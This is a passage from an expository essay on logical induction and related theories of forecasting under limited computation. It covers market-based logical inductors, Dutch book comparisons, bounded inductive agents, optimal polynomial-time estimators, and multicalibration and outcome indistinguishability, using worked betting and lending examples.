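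The prices are also **coherent** in the limit, meaning that they obey the rules of probability exactly. Theorems cost $1 and statements that the axioms refute cost nothing. If the axioms rule out A and B being true together, the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B. A statement that the axioms leave open ends up with a price strictly between $0 and $1. If its price fell towards zero, a trader could buy successive tickets for at most 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 on an unlimited number of tickets, and there would always be an open world in which all of them pay.

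Some of this coherence is timely. In the earlier example, for each number *n*, exactly one of the statements "the program outputs 0", "the program outputs 1" and "the program outputs 2" is true. Their prices on day *n* add up to nearly $1 for large *n*, even if nobody can yet tell which one is true.

The market **learns frequencies** in a timely way. Take a list of digits of pi so far out that nobody could compute digit *n* of the list by day *n*. Suppose that 7s make up 10% of the list, and that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out an infinite part of the list where 7s have a different frequency. Then the day-*n* price of "digit *n* of the list is a 7" tends to 10 cents. The proof uses almost the same trader as before. If the price were below 9 cents on infinitely many days, the trader could profit by buying on those days, because one ticket in ten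 pays $1. The price of each statement still goes to $0 or $1 once the deductive process settles it.

**Calibration** holds only as a long-run average. If infinitely many statements in a list cost about 80 cents on their day, the running fraction of them that are true either converges to about 80% or keeps returning to about 80% without converging.

An example shows why the qualification is needed. Suppose a list consists of clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on statements, and each cluster is tied to its own far digit of pi. All the statements in a cluster are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. For someone who cannot predict the digits, 50 cents is the right price for every statement. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 statements are true, and if the next cluster is then false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are.

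Unbiasedness is closer to Arbital's definition of efficiency. A polynomial-time rule picks statements from the list, and its choices may depend continuously on the prices. If a fast program can determine whether each chosen statement is true before the rule picks the next, the average difference between price and truth tends to zero. This is a version of epistemic efficiency relative to fast algorithms instead of people, but it covers only persistent errors and requires feedback.

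A logical inductor can have **self-knowledge** because a program computes its prices and arithmetic can describe programs, so some statements are about the prices themselves. One example is "φ<sub>n</sub> costs between 60 and 70 cents on day *n*". For large *n*, this statement's price that same day is close to $1 if it is true and close to zero if it is false, except when the price of φ<sub>n</sub> is very near 60 or 70 cents.

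The exception prevents a paradox. The statement "this statement costs less than 50 cents on day *n*" is true if its price that day is below 50 cents and false otherwise. Dawid's weather, where it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, poses the same problem, and continuity solves both. The statement's price tends to 50 cents and is so close to it that no permitted trader can profit from guessing which side it is on. If we replace 50 cents with 80 in the statement, the price tends to 80 cents.

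**Trust in future beliefs** is timely too. The price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day *n* is close to its expected price on a later day, such as day 2*n*. This expectation is calculated from the current prices of statements about future prices. If the expected price were reliably higher, a trader could profit by buying now. Similarly, the price of a statement, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, is at least about 95 cents, even if its price today is low. A person with such beliefs would assume that if she later becomes convinced of something, it will be for good reasons.

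This trust needs an exception for self-referential statements. Suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price on day 2*n* is less than 50 cents. If we learn that its price that day will be exactly 50 cents, we know that the statement is false, so we should not adopt the future price. The theorem therefore uses a condition that takes effect gradually as the future price passes the threshold.

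### Every logical inductor is equivalent to a market

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm simulates a market, but a different kind of program could also produce prices that meet the criterion. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues, with a proof, that there is always a market of traders that produces the same prices.

If a trader T cannot exploit a sequence of prices, a market containing T and a trader M that always does the opposite of T can produce those prices. When T buys three tickets, M sells three, so supply equals demand at the given prices.

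So far, the argument would work for any prices. The proof therefore requires both traders to have limited budgets and to stop trading when they run out of money. M loses whatever T gains, so if T exploited the prices, M would eventually run out of money and could no longer balance T's trades. But if T's gains have an upper limit, M can balance T's trades forever with a budget above that limit.

Wentworth extends the argument to all polynomial-time traders by letting M take the other side of their combined trades. He requires only that the traders' total budget be finite, which is not quite enough. Traders with budgets of 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on might each gain $1. None of them would exploit the prices, but M's losses would have no limit. We can fix this by scaling down each trader's trades so that their largest possible gains also have a finite sum.

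According to the essay, logical inductors therefore differ only in the traders' budgets and the choice of M. This explains little about how a particular logical inductor works, because the proof constructs M from the prices, and nearly all the knowledge in the prices may come from M. A commenter on the essay points out that no trader balances the firm's trades in the original algorithm. MarketMaker takes the other side, and can lose at most $1 by doing so.

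Economists often argue that someone nobody can exploit must act as if she were maximising a single utility function. Wentworth suggests that under weaker assumptions, similar arguments may show only that she acts like a market.

### Comparison with the Dutch book argument

Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weaker version of the requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the forecaster. The two requirements differ in who may bet, what counts as failure and what avoiding failure implies.

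| | Dutch book argument | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Who bets | A bookmaker who may use any logical fact | Polynomial-time programs with continuous trades |
| What counts as failure | A finite set of bets that loses for certain | Unlimited plausible gains for a trader that risks a limited loss |
| What follows from avoiding failure | Probabilities obey the rules at once | Prices obey the rules in the limit, and many patterns in a timely manner |

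The Dutch book argument is appealing partly because all the rules of probability follow from one requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar case for their criterion. They list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a method of handling logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and found that ten more followed. This is some evidence that the criterion captures an important part of good reasoning about mathematics, although a reasoner could have all ten and still be badly wrong for any finite length of time.

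The criterion is stricter than the Dutch book requirement in one respect. A Dutch book has to make money in every possible world, but a trader can exploit prices by making unlimited gains in only some of the worlds still open. The trader who bought tickets on an unsettled statement for 50, 25 and 12.5 cents, for example, might never receive any money.

In other respects the criterion is much more lenient. A logical inductor can charge 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on a true statement about a digit of pi, even though this is a Dutch book in the classical sense. Someone who has calculated the digit can buy the ticket and gain 90 cents, but this does not count as exploitation.

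The criterion has to allow such losses because a program can contain lucky guesses. For every true statement, some trader is programmed to buy a ticket on it. To stop all these traders from making any profit, the prices would have to be right about every statement from the start. But a program has a finite length, so it can store only a finite number of lucky guesses. To keep winning forever, it needs a rule that also works on new statements. The criterion therefore avoids the problem with the class of all conceivable agents, which always includes one whose endless list of purchases happens to be right.

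## What logical induction leaves out, and bounded alternatives

The logical induction criterion only forbids unlimited gains, so a trader can win any finite amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the earlier example, in which we set every price to zero on day 23, extends to any finite number of days. Suppose we set every price in a logical inductor to 50 cents for the first million days. A trader who buys 1,000 tickets a day on theorems that already have proofs gains $500 a day, or $500 million in all. The market is still a logical inductor, because these gains stop after the millionth day.

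So no finite record of prices can show whether a market meets the criterion. A market could still meet it after a million days of absurd prices, or fail it after a million days of perfect ones if the prices were absurd from then on.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, suggests that an agent could use a logical inductor to estimate whether another program will cooperate with it before it can prove the answer. If the agent has to decide today, it cannot work out from the logical induction criterion alone how far to trust the inductor's current price.

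### Finite guarantees

We calculated a limit on each trader's gain under Garrabrant and colleagues' own algorithm. The trader that buys underpriced theorems needs a budget of only $1, so if it is tenth on the list of traders, its limit is about $6,100. It earns at least 5 cents on each settled ticket, so it can buy at most about 123,000 tickets. But if the list runs from the shortest programs to the longest, a 20-bit program can be a million places down, where the limit has more than 300,000 digits.

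Even a small limit would apply to the number of tickets, not the number of days. The trader never holds more than one unsettled ticket, so it can't buy another while it waits for a proof. During that time, the market can misprice other theorems every day without losing anything to the trader.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also does not yet give a useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. Users also cannot make the algorithm concentrate on a question they care about, such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes).

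A usable guarantee would need to state the family of questions, the number of questions, the traders it covers, the most they can gain, the probability that the guarantee fails, and the computing time the forecaster needs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) states part of this. It assumes that on a given family of questions, the AI's probability is within δ of the one a full computation would give, except with a small probability β. If δ is 3 percentage points and β is 1%, an answer of 60% means the full computation would give between 57% and 63%, with at most a 1% chance of a larger error. The paper says more computing power reduces δ, but the formula does not show how much is needed to reach a δ of 3 points.

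Restricting the class of traders makes finite bounds easier to prove. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) uses a finite set of bettors, and the bound in one of its lemmas depends on the number of bettors only through its logarithm, much as bounds in online forecasting depend on the number of experts.

*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) gives an explicit bound for agents that generate rules for themselves. For a run of *k*² + *k* rounds, the average regret is at most

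(2 + ln 2)/*k* + 2<sup>−*k*</sup> + 1/(4*k*²).

This bound is about 0.27 after 110 rounds and 0.027 after 10,100. A computer-checked proof, written in the language Lean, shows that it tends to zero. The result covers only a restricted model with a complete way of validating the rules, and each run length needs its own controller. The paper says the result is not a guarantee for arbitrary language models.

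Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a more practical experiment, which they had not tried. One could choose a narrow subject, restrict the traders to very fast programs, and use standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. Such a system might learn logical patterns well, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

### Averaging two logical inductors

The criterion also leaves open which prices to state. Two logical inductors that work from the same axioms can disagree for any finite time. Averaging their prices looks like a safe compromise, but the forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* shows that the average may not be a logical inductor. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.)

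The counterexample uses a weak inductor and a strong one that has far more computing time:

1. For each *n*, write a statement that is true exactly when the weak inductor's price for it on day *n* is below 50 cents. As we saw with self-referential statements, the weak inductor's price for it on that day tends to 50 cents.
2. Count the steps needed to compute the weak inductor's price. Construct the strong inductor so that no trader whose running time is polynomial in that number can exploit it. This covers all the ordinary polynomial-time traders, so the strong inductor also meets the original criterion.
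3. Some of the traders it covers have time to compute the weak inductor's price and see whether the statement is true. The strong inductor's price must therefore tend to $1 for the true statements and to zero for the false ones.
4. The average of the two prices approaches 75 cents for the true statements and 25 cents for the false ones.
5. A trader who sees only the average buys when it is near 75 cents and sells when it is near 25, then waits for the statement to be settled before trading again. After a finite number of early mistakes, it gains about 25 cents each time, without limit.

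The trader does not need to compute anything difficult, because the strong inductor has already done so and the average still shows the answer.

Averaging can likewise make a weather forecast both more accurate and easier to beat. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Ann says 50% every day, while Ben always knows the answer and says 0% or 100%. Their average is 25% on dry days and 75% on wet ones, which gives a Brier score of 0.0625, much better than Ann's 0.25. But somebody who sees only Ann's forecasts cannot profit from them, whereas somebody who sees only the average can gain 25 cents on every ticket.

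Pooling efficient forecasters' predictions therefore does not guarantee an efficient forecast. One remedy is to correct the pooled forecast using its past record, moving 75% up to 100% and 25% down to 0%. Another is to weight forecasters by their past success, as in the method for following the best expert. If Ann and Ben start with equal weights, Ben has 1,024 times Ann's weight after ten days. The pooled forecast on a wet day is then 99.95%.

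The counterexample relies on a large difference in computing power, so it does not show that averaging fails for inductors of similar strength. Both inductors also eventually learn whether each statement is true, so the average of their prices becomes correct too, and the trader profits only from the earlier prices.

### Adding a trading fee

Garrabrant and colleagues' traders pay nothing to trade. What follows is a derivation from their proofs and not a published result.

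Suppose traders pay a fee of 2 cents for each ticket they buy or sell, and we require only that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the prices after fees. Every logical inductor still qualifies, since fees only reduce gains. But many other markets now qualify too, such as a logical inductor with every price lowered by 2 cents, stopping at zero. A buyer saves at most 2 cents on each ticket and pays 2 cents in fees, while a seller receives no more than before and also pays the fee. So a trader who could exploit the lowered prices after fees could also have exploited the original prices without fees.

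As in financial markets, traders stop correcting an error once it is smaller than the cost of trading on it. The earlier proofs still work if each trader waits until the error exceeds the fee, but they give weaker conclusions:

| Property | No fee | Fee of 2 cents per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Price of theorem *n* on day *n* | Tends to $1 | Can stay at 98 cents |
| Price of "this far digit of pi is a 7" | Tends to 10 cents | Can stay anywhere from 8 to 12 cents |
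| Total price of ten statements, exactly one of them true | Tends to $1 | Can stay anywhere from 80 cents to $1.20 |
| Price of a statement the axioms leave open | Converges | Can keep swinging by 4 cents |
| Where that price can end up | Strictly between $0 and $1 | Can reach $0 or $1 |

Small errors add up across related statements, because a trader who corrects a total must pay the fee on every ticket in it. Buying all ten tickets for 80 cents costs another 20 cents in fees, which leaves no profit.

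The last property in the table no longer holds at all. Its proof relied on a trader who could buy an unlimited number of tickets for $1 in total as the price fell. With a fee of 2 cents per ticket, $1 buys at most 50 tickets, so the trader's possible gain is limited and the price can fall to zero.

These results depend on the form of the fee. Kalshi's fee of 7 cents times *p*(1 − *p*) is almost zero for prices near $0 and $1. At 98 cents the fee is only 0.14 cents, so a trader still gains by buying tickets on a theorem, and the price must still tend to $1. The fee is also never more than 7% of the price, so a trader can again buy unlimited tickets on an open statement as its price falls to zero. Under this fee, the tolerance is widest for prices near 50 cents.

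### Markets without a built-in logic

A logical inductor's prices obey the usual rules of logic partly because the criterion assumes them. In every open world, exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so a ticket on the statement and a ticket on its negation are together worth $1. Abram Demski drops this assumption in his market logic and asks which logic results from the exchanges that a market allows.

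In Demski's market, people can trade any goods whose prices stay between $0 and $1. A market-maker accepts every exchange that cannot cost it money. For instance, it always accepts a ticket on "rain tomorrow" in return for one on "rain and clouds tomorrow", because the rain ticket pays whenever the other does. This exchange corresponds to the rule that "rain and clouds" implies "rain". Negation corresponds to selling a ticket the seller does not own. The seller must set aside $1 as security, so the position is worth $1 minus the ticket's price. Demski also describes a version by Sam Eisenstat that uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a statement and its negation need not add up to $1.

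Demski's proposal is a sketch, without an algorithm or an existence theorem like Garrabrant and colleagues'. But it draws attention to an assumption in Dutch book arguments. Suppose somebody buys a ticket on a statement and another on its negation for 49 cents each. If the axioms never settle the statement, neither ticket pays, and the buyer makes the supposedly certain 2 cents only if somebody will exchange the pair for $1.

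Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction depends on a chosen set of axioms and cannot explain why we should believe them. They propose tickets that work as moves in a game. The holder of a ticket on "some number has this property" can exchange it for a ticket on "at least one number on this list has it", for any finite list. The price is then what traders would pay to play the game, which may differ from their probability that the statement is true.

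### Testing promises of reward

Logical inductors set prices but do not choose actions. An obvious way for an agent to use one is to choose the option with the highest expected reward at the current prices. But if the agent is a computer program, logic already determines what it will choose. To evaluate an option it will reject, it has to work out what would follow from a false statement about its own program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Mathematicians could give sensible answers in 1993, but the theorem was proved in 1994, and in standard logic anything follows from denying a proven theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor handles such questions well.

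Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by judging an agent only on rewards it actually receives. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between $0 and $1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* relative to a class of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

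- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. In these tests, the total by which rewards fall short of promises must grow without limit.

In our terms, no hypothesis in the class can keep promising more than the agent expects and also keep its promises.

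One example shows how the conditions work together. In each round, the agent chooses between a stated sum of money and a bet that pays $1 if a particular far-out binary digit of pi is 1. Suppose the agent cannot predict these digits and the stated sum alternates between 30 and 60 cents.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the stated sum and promises exactly that amount. It never breaks its promise, so from some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least the stated sum.
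2. Another always recommends the digit and promises 49 cents. If the agent keeps testing it, the average reward is 50 cents, so it more than keeps its promise. The agent's estimate must therefore also be at least 49 cents in all but finitely many rounds, and similar hypotheses can raise this as close to 50 cents as we like.
3. The agent's estimates now average at least about 55 cents, and it may not overestimate. It can earn that much only by almost always betting on the digit when the stated sum is 30 cents and taking the sum when it is 60.

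Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, the hypotheses bid the reward they promise, up to the money they have. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner receives the resulting reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance so that it can eventually afford another test.

Larger allowances let hypotheses bid higher sooner, but they loosen the limit on the agent's overestimation. In their example, hypothesis *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) dollars in round *n*. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowances paid, so it averages at most 1.2 cents per round after 1,000 rounds. But unless the tenth hypothesis makes money by winning with lower bids, it has to wait about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> rounds before it can bid 50 cents. Replacing *n* with its square root shortens the wait to about 660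 rounds, but at that point the limit on average overestimation is still 12 cents.

Their theorems guarantee that if some option reliably pays at least a certain amount, and a fast program can identify both the option and the amount, the agent earns at least that much on average in the long run. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. They prove that, except in trivial cases, no agent can do this within the hypotheses' own time limit.

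The theory also differs from regret minimisation. Suppose one option pays 50 cents for certain, and another pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option and nothing otherwise. An agent that does not randomise has a regret of 50 cents whichever option it chooses, because the other would have paid 50 cents more. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the certain 50 cents. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require tossing a coin to reduce regret, especially since this can lower the reward the agent receives.

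Like logical induction, the criterion leaves a lot undetermined. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some pairs of agents that satisfy the criterion can learn to cooperate, and others can learn to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for games in general, such agents can learn almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than that player could guarantee with a single fixed action. They leave open whether some version of the criterion would also make the agent's beliefs coherent, as a logical inductor's prices are in the limit.

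### Errors that no fast algorithm can predict

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, considers questions that a computer could settle in a known time. Suppose a car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. You cannot factor it in your head, but about 6% of numbers of that size are prime. You can see that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, which raises the chance to a little over 20%. At these odds you need only a 9% chance to break even, so you should take the bet. (You would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

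Kosoy's definition concerns random questions from a known distribution, such as whether a random *k*-digit number is prime. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the answer for *x* is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time algorithm *P* is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every other polynomial-time algorithm *Q*,

E[(*P*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))²] ≤ E[(*Q*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))²] + ε(*k*),

where E is the average over the random questions and ε(*k*) shrinks to zero as *k* grows. No fast algorithm has a noticeably better Brier score.

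An alternative definition requires that no fast algorithm can produce numbers *S*(*x*) that correlate with the errors:

|E[(*P*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)) *S*(*x*)]| ≤ ε(*k*).

If we read *S*(*x*) as the number of tickets a trader sells, this limits the trader's average profit to ε(*k*). Kosoy proves that, under suitable conditions, each definition implies the other, although going from scores to correlations turns an error of ε into one of about √ε. This is the squared relationship between scores and profits described at the start. For example, if no fast algorithm can improve the score by more than 0.0001, no fast trader who stakes at most one ticket can earn more than 1 cent per question.

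Kosoy's estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. They are calibrated under some conditions, and adding the estimates for two mutually exclusive properties gives a good estimate for having either one.

Kosoy's estimators are also almost unique. Suppose *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> both satisfy the correlation definition. A fast algorithm can compute *P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>2</sub>, so we can use this difference as *S*. Neither estimator's errors correlate with *S*. Subtracting one condition from the other shows that the average of (*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>2</sub>)² is close to zero, so the two nearly always agree. Averaging them is therefore harmless, unlike averaging logical inductors. The strong inductor in the counterexample could use more computing time than the traders, but Kosoy's estimators have the same time limit as the algorithms they are compared with.

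Finding such an estimator is harder. Kosoy proves that one exists for every problem of this kind if the algorithm can receive a short piece of advice for each problem size. The advice is the best short program for that size, and the theorem gives no method for finding it.

A second theorem gives a method when we can generate random questions together with their answers, or at least with unbiased estimates of the answers. For example, we might ask whether the smaller factor of a large product of two primes ends in 1. Answering this may require factoring the number, but we can easily produce solved examples by choosing two primes and multiplying them. Kosoy's estimator runs every program up to a certain length on many solved examples and uses the one with the lowest squared error. With programs of up to 20 bits, it tests about 2 million programs on 160,000 examples each, for a total of more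 than 300 billion runs.

The number of runs grows only polynomially, because the permitted program length grows very slowly with the size of the problem. But the method needs solved examples from the same distribution as the questions it will face. For factoring, we can generate as many as we like by multiplying pairs of primes, but we have no way to generate thousands of elections from the same distribution as next year's.

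## Predictions that a class of tests cannot tell from reality

Unlike election forecasters, banks and hospitals keep records of thousands of similar cases with known outcomes. These records allow guarantees that hold after a finite number of cases.

Research on these guarantees began with a concern about fairness. Suppose members of a poor community seldom repay mortgages, and a bank's algorithm gives all of them the same low probability of repaying. The forecasts may be calibrated for the community as a whole, but they are far too low for members with good jobs and savings. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen class. The groups may overlap and may number in the millions.

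The definition includes a tolerance α. Forecasts are α-calibrated on a group if, after we set aside at most a fraction α of its members, the average true probability among those with forecast *v* is within α of *v*. They are α-multicalibrated on a class of groups if they are α-calibrated on every group in it. If α is 0.05, about 55% to 65% of the self-employed applicants with a 60% forecast should repay. We set some members aside because some forecasts are given to too few people to check.

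### Finding errors and correcting them

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm can start from any forecasts, such as 50% for everybody. It then works as follows:

1. Take a group in the class and a forecast value, and find the members of the group who have that forecast.
2. If there are enough of them, compare the forecast with the share for whom the event happened.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, change the forecast for these people to match the share.
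4. Repeat until no group and forecast value need correcting.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 loan applicants repay, and a bank gives everyone a 60% forecast. The class contains two groups, the self-employed and people under 30. Each has 400 members, and 200 people belong to both. The repayment rate is 80% for those who are only self-employed, 40% for those who are only under 30, and 60% for everyone else. The forecasts are calibrated overall, but the algorithm makes six corrections:

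| Group and current forecast | People | New forecast | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, 60% | 400 | 70% | 0.236 |
| Under 30, 70% | 200 | 60% | 0.234 |
| Self-employed, 70% | 200 | 80% | 0.232 |
| Under 30, 60% | 400 | 50% | 0.228 |
| Self-employed, 50% | 200 | 60% | 0.226 |
| Under 30, 50% | 200 | 40% | 0.224 |

The first correction makes the average forecast correct for the self-employed but makes the forecast worse for the self-employed under 30. The second correction fixes this. At the end, every forecast equals the true repayment rate.

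The Brier score, which started at 0.240, falls at every step. As we saw at the start, correcting a forecast by *d* lowers the score on the affected cases by *d*². If those cases make up a fraction β of the population, the overall score falls by β*d*². The first correction changed the forecasts for 40% of the applicants by 10 percentage points, so it lowered the score by 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004.

The algorithm can make only a limited number of corrections. It makes one only when the error exceeds α and the affected people make up at least a fraction β of the population, so each correction lowers the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities by at least βα². If all the forecasts start at 50%, that average is at most 1/4, and it can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(4βα²) corrections. With α at 5 percentage points and β at 1% of the population, the limit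 is 10,000. The limit is somewhat higher when the algorithm has to estimate the errors from data.

The limit does not depend on the number of groups in the class or on how complicated the true probabilities are. It also means that this kind of fairness requires almost no loss of accuracy. A bank can run the algorithm on its best existing model, and large changes to the forecasts will improve them.

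### How many cases are enough

The example used the true repayment rates, but a real bank has only a sample of past applicants. If the algorithm checks the same records thousands of times, and each check depends on earlier corrections, it may correct for coincidences in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit its access to the records. The algorithm submits its current forecast for a set of people, and receives a slightly randomised estimate of the true rate only if the forecast is far off.

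*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, ignoring constants and logarithms, about 1/ε³ cases are necessary and sufficient for an average calibration error of ε within each group. For an error of one percentage point, that is a million cases. The original algorithm's guarantee, converted to the same measure, requires 1/ε⁷ cases, or 100 trillion.

Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε² cases, or 10,000 when ε is 0.01, because one can estimate the overall average and forecast it for everyone. The same rate is possible for a small, fixed set of groups, because one can sort people by every combination of memberships, such as the four in the bank's example, and forecast the average for each. This method soon stops being useful as the number of groups grows, since 20 groups can produce about a million combinations.

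### Real outcomes and simulated ones

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) approach the same problem by asking whether anyone could distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecasts. Suppose a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either what really happened or a random draw based on the program's forecast. If the forecast is a 70% chance of survival, the simulated patient survives with a probability of 70%.

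A test *A* takes the file *i* and the outcome, and returns 1 or 0. Let *y* be the real outcome and *ỹ* the simulated one. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if every test in the class satisfies

|Pr[*A*(*i*, *y*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*i*, *ỹ*) = 1]| ≤ ε.

A forecaster fails if a test returns 1 more or less often on simulated outcomes than on real ones. This differs from Sandroni's theorem, where returning 1 means the forecaster passes.

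Forecasts can satisfy this condition without being close to the true probabilities. Suppose it is already determined which half of a group of patients will survive, but no efficient test can identify them. Then no efficient test can distinguish a forecast of 50% for everyone from reality, even though the forecast is off by 50 percentage points for every patient. The far digits of pi are similarly fixed but unpredictable to anyone without the time to compute them.

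Dwork and colleagues define four levels, according to how much of the program the board may inspect:

| Level | What the board sees besides the file and outcome | Program size that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Proportional to *s*/ε² |
| Sample access | The forecast for this patient | Proportional to *s*/ε² |
| Oracle access | Forecasts for any patients it asks about | *s* × *q* to a power of order 1/ε² |
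| Code access | The program itself | Doubly exponential in a power of 1/ε |

Here *s* is the size of the largest test and *q* is the number of forecasts it may request. Indistinguishability under sample access is equivalent to multicalibration, in that each implies the other for closely related classes of groups and tests. When tests have no access to the forecasts, indistinguishability is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a weaker condition that requires only that the average forecast in each group be right.

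The stronger levels take more computation because the program grows faster. Dwork and colleagues build it much as before, by adding a correction each time a test succeeds. At the lower two levels, each correction adds about one copy of the successful test. With oracle access, the test may call the program *q* times, so the new version contains about *q* copies of the old one. If *q* is 10, six corrections produce about a million copies of the original program. With code access, the tests may also take longer to run as the program gets longer.

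Some of this growth seems unavoidable. Suppose the outcomes depend on the number of groups of five mutual acquaintances in a social network. Counting these groups directly is slow, but a board with oracle access can do it faster by querying the program for the number of groups of four among each person's acquaintances. Adding up the answers and dividing by five gives the number of groups of five. A series of quick tests like this can force the program to count groups of any size *k*. Computer scientists believe that the time this takes grows exponentially with *k*.

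Dwork and colleagues argue that when courts use a program to predict reoffending, auditors should at least be able to query it. An auditor who can query the program can run much stronger tests than one with the same computing power who sees only its past forecasts.

### Every test is a trader

A test that tells real outcomes from simulated ones is also a betting strategy. For a given person, write *f*(1) for what the test returns if the event happens and *f*(0) for what it returns if it does not. Simulated outcomes average *p*, the forecast, so the test's average result on real outcomes exceeds its average on simulated ones by

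E[(*f*(1) − *f*(0))(*y* − *p*)].

This is the average profit of a trader who buys *f*(1) − *f*(0) tickets on each person.

One test returns 1 if an applicant is self-employed and repaid. With the bank's original 60% forecasts, it returns 1 for 28% of real applicants and 24% of simulated ones. The matching trader buys a ticket on each of the 400 self-employed applicants, paying $240 and receiving $280. The $40 profit is 4 cents for each of the 1,000 applicants, which equals the 4-point difference between the two percentages. Conversely, any rule that buys or sells at most one ticket per person corresponds to a test, if we let tests toss coins.

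The expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration error, is the average gap between a forecast and how often the event happens after that forecast. Gopalan and Hu (2025) show in their survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, that this error equals the most that a trader who sees only the forecasts can earn per question with stakes of up to one ticket.

Shafer's measure of evidence, the factor by which a bettor's money has grown, also works for testing calibration. According to *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), an auditor who wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm can reject calibration as soon as the measure reaches 20, without fixing the number of cases in advance.

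### Limits of the translation

The match is exact for averages over a population when the test uses one outcome at a time, but it can fail when the test uses several. Suppose that in every couple either both partners catch a virus or neither does, and a forecaster gives each person a 50% chance. Partners' real outcomes are always the same, while separately simulated ones agree only half the time, so a test that compares partners can easily tell the two apart. But a trader who has to bet before either outcome is known gains nothing on average, because each ticket is worth the 50 cents it costs. To profit, the trader would need a ticket on both partners catching the virus, which the forecaster has not priced.

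The guarantee also does little to constrain individual predictions. Gopalan and Hu note that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 30% and 60%, because each is right on average over a different set of days. A trader could then buy a contract that pays $1 if it rains from the first forecaster for 30 cents, sell it to the second for 60 cents, and profit whether or not it rains.

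A guarantee based on past records applies only to new cases from the same population. If a recession begins, the bank's forecasts may become much too high for the self-employed, and a trader can profit until the bank collects new data. Defensive forecasting does not need a fixed population. According to *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026), many algorithms for multicalibration on sequences are versions of it. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasts can be outcome indistinguishable for a chosen set of continuous tests, but only in retrospect. This means we can treat the past outcomes as if they were coin tosses weighted by the forecasts, whatever really produced them.

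### Cheaper versions

*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) compares multicalibration with two weaker standards. In betting terms, multiaccuracy protects against traders who bet using only the groups a person belongs to. Calibrated multiaccuracy also protects against traders who use only the forecast. Multicalibration adds protection against traders who combine the two.

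For example, suppose a bank forecasts a 40% chance of repayment for half its applicants and 80% for the other half. Half of each group is self-employed. Among the self-employed, 50% of those with the lower forecast repay and 70% of those with the higher one. Among the others, the rates are 30% and 90%. The forecasts are calibrated overall, and their average is right for both the self-employed and the others. But if a ticket pays $1 when an applicant repays, a trader can gain an average of 10 cents a ticket on the self-employed by buying at 40 cents and selling at 80.

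Multiaccuracy alone can be a weak guarantee. If some simple rule in the class predicts a yes-or-no outcome correctly 90% of the time, a theorem by Casacuberta and colleagues implies that multiaccurate forecasts, rounded to yes or no, will be right at least 80% of the time. If the best rule is right only 75% of the time, the rounded forecasts may be no better than guessing. Forecasts that are also calibrated overall are not much harder to achieve, and rounding them predicts at least as well as the best rule in the class. Casacuberta and colleagues call this combination the "Goldilocks zone", although some results in learning theory still need full multicalibration.

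### What miscalibration costs a decision maker

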